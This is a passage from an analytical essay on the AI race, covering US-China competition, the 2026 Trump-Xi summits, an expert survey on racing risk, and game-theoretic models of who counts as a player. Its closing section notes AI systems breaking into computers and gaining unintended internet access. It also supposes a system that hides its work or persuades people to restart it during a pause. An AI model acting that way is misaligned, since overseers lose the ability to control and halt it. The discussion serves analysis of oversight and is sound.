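Investment figures are similarly ambiguous. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out Chinese race. But the comparison leaves out much of what the state spends and what large companies spend on their own data centers. In 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years, and its chief executive has described superintelligence as the ultimate goal. So some Chinese companies may be racing toward superintelligence even if their government has other priorities.

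American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that chips the United States had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped. If Beijing was discouraging purchases to help Chinese chipmakers, it was putting self-reliance ahead of speed, but the delay is not evidence of what China wants if Washington was the obstacle.

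In late 2026, the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and are some months behind the best American models. Chinese developers may be racing as fast as their chips allow, in which case they would overtake any American company that paused for long, or they may be content to follow at lower cost. A developer seeking a decisive lead would be unlikely to give its best models to its competitors, though it might release some to win users and keep stronger ones to itself.

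The lag itself barely helps to decide between these readings. Suppose an American company initially thinks China is 50% likely to be racing. It also thinks a lag this large is 80% likely if China is racing with too few chips, and 70% likely if China is content to follow. Seeing the lag should then raise its estimate that China is racing to only 53%. Export controls may protect the American lead, but they also make it harder to tell whether China is behind by choice or for lack of chips.

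Even proof that China was racing wouldn't show that it would keep racing during a joint pause, since it might be racing only because it expects the United States to race.

### The talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they discussed AI but, according to Stan, signed nothing. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

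The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

The reported agreements don't limit how fast either country develops AI, so they fall far short of the global coordination that Amodei and OpenAI had called for. The understanding about military decisions covers only how armed forces use AI. An optimist could still see steady progress from May to November, and a working channel might prevent one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

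Trump's and Xi's public statements differed more than their agreements suggest. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said AI should remain under human control. Xi's position may be sincere, but he also risks little by taking it. A country that is behind gains when the country ahead slows down, and since Trump opposed regulation, Xi didn't have to say what limits China would accept.

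A Chinese official looking at the United States in the same way could find good reasons to expect it to keep racing. Trump had said that pacing would give China an advantage. According to BigGo Finance, his government tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over chips and export controls were unresolved. Amodei's forecast that authoritarian countries wouldn't stop will remain untested until one government offers the other a slowdown that both can verify.

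### How much harm experts expect from racing

Racing can do harm whether or not the fears behind it are correct. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

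One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", which the survey defined as developers or states racing for advantage and becoming more likely to release unsafe AI as a result. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it involved more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

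On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments added no new safeguards (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). The risk's average severity was 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to about 7%. Their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5% to about 12%.

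Experts may have thought racing was relatively easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues warn that their data can't establish this. The second scenario also assumes that companies and governments make the effort, though fear of rivals is one reason they might not. One expert suggested that developers could restrain the race by forming a jointly owned insurance company and using it to police one another, but was less certain what could work between countries.

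Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and just 68 of the 272 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics. People who study racing may worry about it more than others, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only 17 of the 211 experts who gave a region were from Asia, so the results are weak evidence of how the race looks from China.

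The experts also had different harms in mind. One mentioned a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and blamed competition for pushing companies to make chatbots say whatever keeps people talking. Companies could cause that kind of harm by competing for customers, even if none of them feared that a rival would break an agreement. The experts were estimating how much damage racing might do, so the survey's 16.6% figure would be just as alarming if the developers had misjudged one another.

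## Who or what counts as a player

The AI race has more than two players, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of only two in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The American side includes several companies that compete with one another, and the Chinese side includes a government and companies whose priorities may differ. Any of them may also have new leaders by the time a pause ends.

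A *player* has options, aims and beliefs, and removing or replacing it would change the outcome. An earthquake that wrecks a chip factory can slow a race, but it has no beliefs, so nobody can deter or reassure it. A clerk who stamps export licenses has beliefs, but is not a player if any other clerk would stamp the same forms, because persuading this one would achieve nothing.

### Rivals who may not exist

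A developer that says "if we don't build it, someone else will" may have no particular competitor in mind. A competitor that doesn't exist has no options, aims or beliefs, but the developer's belief in one can still cause a race.

Suppose a company would gain 1 by building a dangerous model, and everyone loses 10 if anybody builds one. The company gets −9 if it builds. If it declines, it gets 0 if nobody else builds and −10 if somebody does. It should build if it thinks the chance of someone else building is above 90%. If it imagines eleven possible builders, each with an independent 20% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 91%, so it builds, even if none of the eleven exists. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer worries that a known rival might never stop, but this company doesn't know whether it has a rival.

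Better information could show that some suspected rivals do not exist. If records of who owns large numbers of advanced chips ruled out four of the eleven, the chance would fall to 79%, and the company would decline.

Philosophers call the reasoning behind "someone else will" the *replaceability argument*. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives the example of a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't taken the job, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine, so her taking the job saves one extra life a week. The same reasoning applies to harmful work. If an engineer turns down a job at a petrochemical company, someone else takes it, and the company probably emits about as much carbon dioxide as before. MacAskill's argument depends on there being more applicants than jobs.

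Tony Blair made a similar argument about British arms exports in 2002, saying that if Britain stopped, the result would be "that someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, which quotes him, objects that even moral theories that judge actions by their consequences can't justify this kind of argument. That objection goes too far if someone else would certainly do exactly the same thing. But among AI developers, this may be certain only because they all use the argument.

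Suppose twelve companies face the payoffs above, and each is sure that at least one of the others will build. All twelve build, and each gets −9. Each was right about the others, but if all twelve had declined, each would have got 0. MacAskill's engineer can treat the other applicants' choices as fixed because they want the job whatever she decides, but a developer can't treat its rivals' choices as fixed if they are building only because they expect someone else to.

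The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such cases in 1975, including a chemist who takes a job in a weapons laboratory because someone else would. According to *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of course notes from Pomona College, Glover was not persuaded by the usual reply, "What if everyone did it?", because it is unclear what "it" is. The result is terrible if every company builds a dangerous model, but if each builds one only when others certainly will, they may all hold back and do no harm, or all twelve may build.

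Glover did have an answer for cases where many people each do a tiny amount of harm. In his example, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' plates. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but each bandit has stolen 100 beans, a whole lunch. Glover counts each bandit's share as real harm. His answer applies if each company adds a little to the danger, but not if a single model would do all the damage and the others would add nothing.

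Philosophers disagree about who is to blame in that case. Derek Parfit held that an act can be wrong because of what a group of acts does together, even if it makes no difference alone. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects this and argues that wrongness depends on the intentions of those who act. On that view, a company that builds AI to make the technology safer might be acting permissibly while one that builds it for profit is not, though both have the same effect.

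A refusal may also have consequences that the replaceability argument leaves out. Glover pointed to *spirals*, in which one act makes similar acts more likely, as when voters abandon a party because others have. Suppose the company's public refusal would lower each possible builder's chance of going ahead from 20% to 15%. The chance that at least one of them builds would then be 83%, so refusing would be worth −8.3, and the company would do better to refuse. Even if another builder is certain to replace the company, it may take longer, say two more years, which would give everyone that much more time to prepare.

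### The same company under later managers

A developer may also expect itself to defect. In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz studied people who make a plan and later abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. He suggested treating the later self almost as another person. Someone who expects to abandon a plan can either bind themselves in advance or choose the best plan they will still want to follow. The game theorist Reinhard Selten later developed what became known as the *agent form* of a game, in which a separate player makes each decision. Selten's agents share the original player's payoffs, but a company's future managers may have different aims from its present ones, particularly if investors have gained influence.

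The table shows an example in which a company decides this year whether to race, and new managers decide next year whether to keep holding back. The rival behaves the same way in every row.

| | Value to this year's managers | Value to next year's managers |
|---|---|---|
| Race from this year | 5 | 5 |
| Hold back in both years | 8 | 4 |
| Hold back this year, race next year | 3 | 6 |

If the company holds back this year, next year's managers will race, because racing is worth 6 to them and holding back is worth only 4. This year's managers would most like the company to hold back in both years, but they can foresee that it would race next year. To them, a late start is worth 3 and racing now is worth 5. They therefore race now because they expect their own company to defect later.

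If this year's managers think there is a chance *s* that their successors will share their aims, holding back is worth 8*s* + 3(1 − *s*), or 3 + 5*s*. They hold back if *s* is above 40%. They can also deter their successors from racing with a penalty for breaking a promise. A penalty of more than 2 would be enough, and it would never have to be imposed.

Rivals have to make the same forecast. In the original stag hunt, a developer holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Suppose it fully trusts the rival's present leaders but thinks there is a 10% chance each year that others will replace them and start to race. The chance that the rival is still holding back is 72.9% after three years and 65.6% after four. So even if the rival's leaders are honest, the developer can rely on their promise for three years but not for four.

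OpenAI's history gives outsiders some reason for this kind of doubt. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version kept almost nothing except the aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. These changes show how easily later managers can rewrite what earlier ones wrote, although a mission statement is a poor guide to how carefully a company trains its models.

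OpenAI tried to protect itself against its own future incentives by capping shareholders' returns. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* says the cap is meant to keep the company from chasing unlimited profit at the risk of deploying something catastrophic. The cap can restrain later managers only if they cannot remove it.

But later managers may have good reasons to change a policy. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and calls this "a misplaced worry". A company that had bound itself permanently in 2019 would have been stuck with that mistake. Altman therefore promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but doesn't promise to keep them. This gives rivals earlier warning of a defection but doesn't protect them from it. A rule that managers could loosen only with an outside body's consent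 would let them learn from experience while making it harder to give way to investors.

### When rivals become one

If two rivals merge, neither has to worry about the other defecting. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, pledging to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The charter leaves the details to individual agreements, but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

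Suppose a careful developer expects to build AGI in 24 months, OpenAI in 27 and a third developer in 30. The leader can spend three extra months on safety before OpenAI overtakes it. If OpenAI stops competing, the leader can spend six months before the third developer overtakes it. If OpenAI's staff and chips also bring the leader's date forward by three months, it can spend nine. OpenAI's promise to stop competing and help the leader therefore makes the world safer only if the leader uses the additional time for safety. If the leader instead finishes in 21 months, everyone else has three months less to prepare.

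The clause is least useful when the race is close, because OpenAI can then say that no other project is about to build AGI *before* it does. OpenAI also decides which projects are value-aligned. The 2018 managers made the promise when the company had far less to lose by stepping aside, but later managers would have to carry it out.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the principles Altman published in April don't mention stepping aside. In them, OpenAI says only that it expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". But the charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website in late June.

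Companies have merged to escape a costly contest before. In 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were fighting over online payments, and many of PayPal's staff were working 100-hour weeks. One of PayPal's leaders, quoted in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, says both sides came to fear a financial crash more than each other and agreed to a 50-50 merger. AI developers might do the same if they came to fear a disaster more than losing. But PayPal and X.com didn't have to trust each other with the future of the world, and a merger of leading AI companies would face antitrust objections. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that subscribers have already sued over an alleged agreement merely to slow down.

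A merger between rivals can end a race. In an earlier example, a developer raced because it faced four rivals, each 10% likely to race. If two of them merged, the chance that at least one rival raced would fall from 34% to 27%, and the developer would hold back. This assumes that the merged company is no more likely to race than either company was before. If pooling their chips made it 20% likely to race, the chance would be 35%, and the developer would still race.

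A state that takes over its country's AI companies can stop them from racing one another, but it may intensify the race with other states. Suppose two countries have three leading companies each. Of the 15 pairs of rivals, six are pairs of companies in the same country, which can sign contracts that a court will enforce. If each government merges its three companies into one national program, only one pair remains, and no court has authority over both. Each program also has the money and chips of three companies, and probably closer ties to the military.

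Two governments can negotiate more easily than six companies, and each can order its own program to stop. Merging players ends a race if the new player includes everyone near the frontier, or if the remaining players can make an agreement they will keep. Otherwise the race continues between larger players. Amodei's plan, in which democratic countries coordinate first and then approach authoritarian ones, could have either result. A democratic bloc might use its combined lead to slow down, or the Chinese government might speed up because it sees the bloc as an attempt to defeat it.

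### When one company is several players

Some companies are better described as several players. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week. The board had the legal power to decide who ran OpenAI, but a rival that had looked only at the board would have predicted the wrong outcome.

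Even if its members' opinions stay the same, a company's decision to pause can depend on who has the power to block or force it. Suppose the board, the staff and the investors each have an independent 70% chance of favoring a pause. If all three must agree, the company pauses 34% of the time. If a majority decides, it pauses 78% of the time, and if any one of them can force a pause, 97%.

Employees can influence a developer without running it, by resigning, refusing certain work, or speaking publicly, as they did in the statement of July 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI was rethinking several safety strategies in response to the fears of employees and others. Employees can also make a company's promises more credible. In the earlier example, if breaking a promise would lead researchers to resign, and next year's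 managers would lose more than 2 as a result, those managers would keep the promise, and this year's managers could safely hold back.

This protection weakens if staff own shares whose value depends on the company staying ahead, or if they believe it must win because it is the most careful. Zarkesh's letter describes this belief at Anthropic. Dissenters who leave may also become rivals, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a "race-like dynamic" toward more powerful models, and Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without their rivalry. If so, Anthropic intensified the competition more than another company in its place would have.

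A divided company is harder for a rival to predict but may be easier to influence. A credible offer of joint restraint can strengthen the people inside who already want to slow down, even if the chief executive isn't convinced. A threat can instead help those who argue that the company has no choice but to race.

### A pattern that outlasts its participants

Replacing the people or the companies may leave the race unchanged. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Alexander asks who perpetuates a system that everyone hates. His answer is Moloch, a god to whom ancient worshippers supposedly sacrificed children. He takes the idea from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and doesn't believe the demon exists. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, he explains that thinking of the system as an agent makes it clearer how little it resembles one.

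Alexander has in mind contests in which one competitor gains an advantage by giving up something they all value. The others must then give it up too or be "replaced by the less scrupulous", a phrase quoted in *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*. Suppose nine careful developers and one careless one start out the same size, and the careful ones grow by 20% a year while the careless one grows by 50%. After ten years, the careless developer is slightly bigger than the other nine combined. Nobody in this example had to expect a defection, so reassuring the careful developers about their rivals would not change the outcome.

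*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives a more general account, based on processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out their steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to go somewhere else can be easier than persuading one person to leave it.

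Critch tells several versions of a story in which companies hand over more and more of their work to AI. In one, they automate managers first, and in another, engineers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with strict regulations loosen them or fall behind. In every version, competition pushes the companies toward trading mainly with one another and eventually using up resources that humans need to survive. Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety standards as a similar process, because any company that keeps its standards falls behind.

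The process has no options, aims or beliefs, so it isn't a player, and Critch advises against treating it as one. It is a feature of the game that results from the payoffs and rules the players face. Changing those payoffs and rules can change the outcome in cases where replacing a player can't.

The word "Moloch" covers games that need different remedies. In one of Alexander's examples, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. They all hate the rules but obey because they expect the others to enforce them. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that someone could admit to their family over dinner that the system is absurd. The family would agree, and the news would spread from one circle of friends to another until nobody enforced the rules. As in a stag hunt, people can escape by changing what they expect of one another.

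Talking helps less in another of the essay's examples, also from Alexander. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms use filters, each earns $700, and if none do, each earns nothing. But whatever the other farms do, a farm that removes its filter saves $300 and loses only $1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so even a farmer who completely trusts the others would remove the filter. The farmers need a rule with a penalty of more than $299 a month. Developers who blame "the race" for their behavior should therefore say which of these situations they think they are in.

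Critics object that talk of processes hides responsibility. One admirer of Alexander's essay concluded from it that much of what is wrong with the world "is the fault of no one". A chief executive who has just cut a safety team could use that conclusion to avoid blame. *Slaying Alexander’s Moloch* notes that an outcome blamed on a trap may be what the people in charge prefer. Its example is the owner of an unsafe sweatshop, who may not care very much about the workers.

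The people in charge may also be wrong about the pressure they face. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that moving fast isn't clearly good for AI developers even if they care only about their own interests. The fact that they are all racing doesn't show otherwise, because people can compete hard without having checked what they stand to win. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, similarly argue that the supposed race between the United States and China isn't worth running. If they are right, a developer that slowed down would lose less than it fears, and the process would be less robust than it appears.

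Critch replies that explanations based on people and on processes are compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. One can try both to give every developer a strong aversion to catastrophe and to reduce the competitive pressure on all of them. This answers part of the objection. A person may have done wrong even if a replacement would have done the same, and the people with the most power to change the rules bear extra responsibility for leaving them alone. But the reply doesn't show how interchangeable today's leaders are. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, Altman agreed within hours to admit outside evaluators, and a different pair of chief executives might not have done so.

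### AI systems that do the research

The developers' own AI systems may become players too. In September, Axios reported, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern" and raised serious unresolved safety questions about AI systems that can help build more powerful successors. An AI system that runs the experiments its developer has chosen is a tool, however good it is, but it can still make the race more dangerous by speeding everyone up, as faster chips would.

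To become a player, an AI system would need options that its developer hadn't chosen to give it or couldn't easily take away. It would also need aims that stayed the same when its instructions changed, and beliefs about what people and other AI systems would do. Finally, its choices would have to affect how fast its developer moved, so that replacing it with an equally capable system with different aims would change the developer's pace.

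The evidence from 2026 is strongest on what options AI systems have. The Hugging Face break-in and the OpenAI research model's access to the internet show that AI systems can find options their developers didn't intend. Neither shows that the systems had lasting aims of their own, since a model may break into a computer only because that helps with its assigned task.

In Pham and colleagues' experiments with the AI race game, replacing one model with another could greatly change how a race went, but so could changing the description of the company's executive. A system whose behavior depends so much on its instructions is closer to a delegate than to an independent player. However, these were simple games, and the models had no stake in the result.

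A system with no aims of its own could also come to decide the pace of research if people stopped exercising judgment. Suppose it proposes 1,000 experiments a month and its supervisors approve 990. Removing the supervisors would change the outcome for only 1% of the proposals, while replacing the system might change nearly all the experiments. The supervisors would still have the authority to stop the research, but a rival would learn more about the company's next move by studying the system than by talking to them.

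If AI systems did become players, two companies could sincerely agree to pause and still fail, because a system that wanted to continue might hide its work or persuade someone to restart it. Its developer would need a way to cut off its access to chips and networks, and outside evaluators would have to test the system's behavior as well as check the company's promises. An AI system could also make a pause easier to keep. A system that reliably refused to do forbidden research would restrain a company's future managers as well as its current ones, unless the future managers could retrain it.

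The table applies the same test to all six candidates.

| Candidate | Does it have options, aims and beliefs? | Would removing or replacing it change the outcome? | How it changes the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent rival | No, if it doesn't exist | Yes, if developers stop believing in it | Find out who could build the technology, and get joint promises from those who could |
| Later self | Yes, once it takes over | Yes, if successors have different aims | Make promises costly to break, with outside consent for changes |
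| Merged players | Yes, as one player | Yes, though the race may move up a level | Include everyone near the frontier, or secure an agreement between the blocs |
| Split players | Yes, separately | Yes, for any group that can block a decision | Find out who can stop or restart development, and strengthen those who favor restraint |
| Process | No | Replacing a participant may change little; changing the rules can change a lot | Change payoffs and rules for everyone |
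| AI systems | Options, increasingly; lasting aims, unclear | Yes, if people mostly approve what the systems propose | Control their access to chips and networks, and test the systems as well as the companies |
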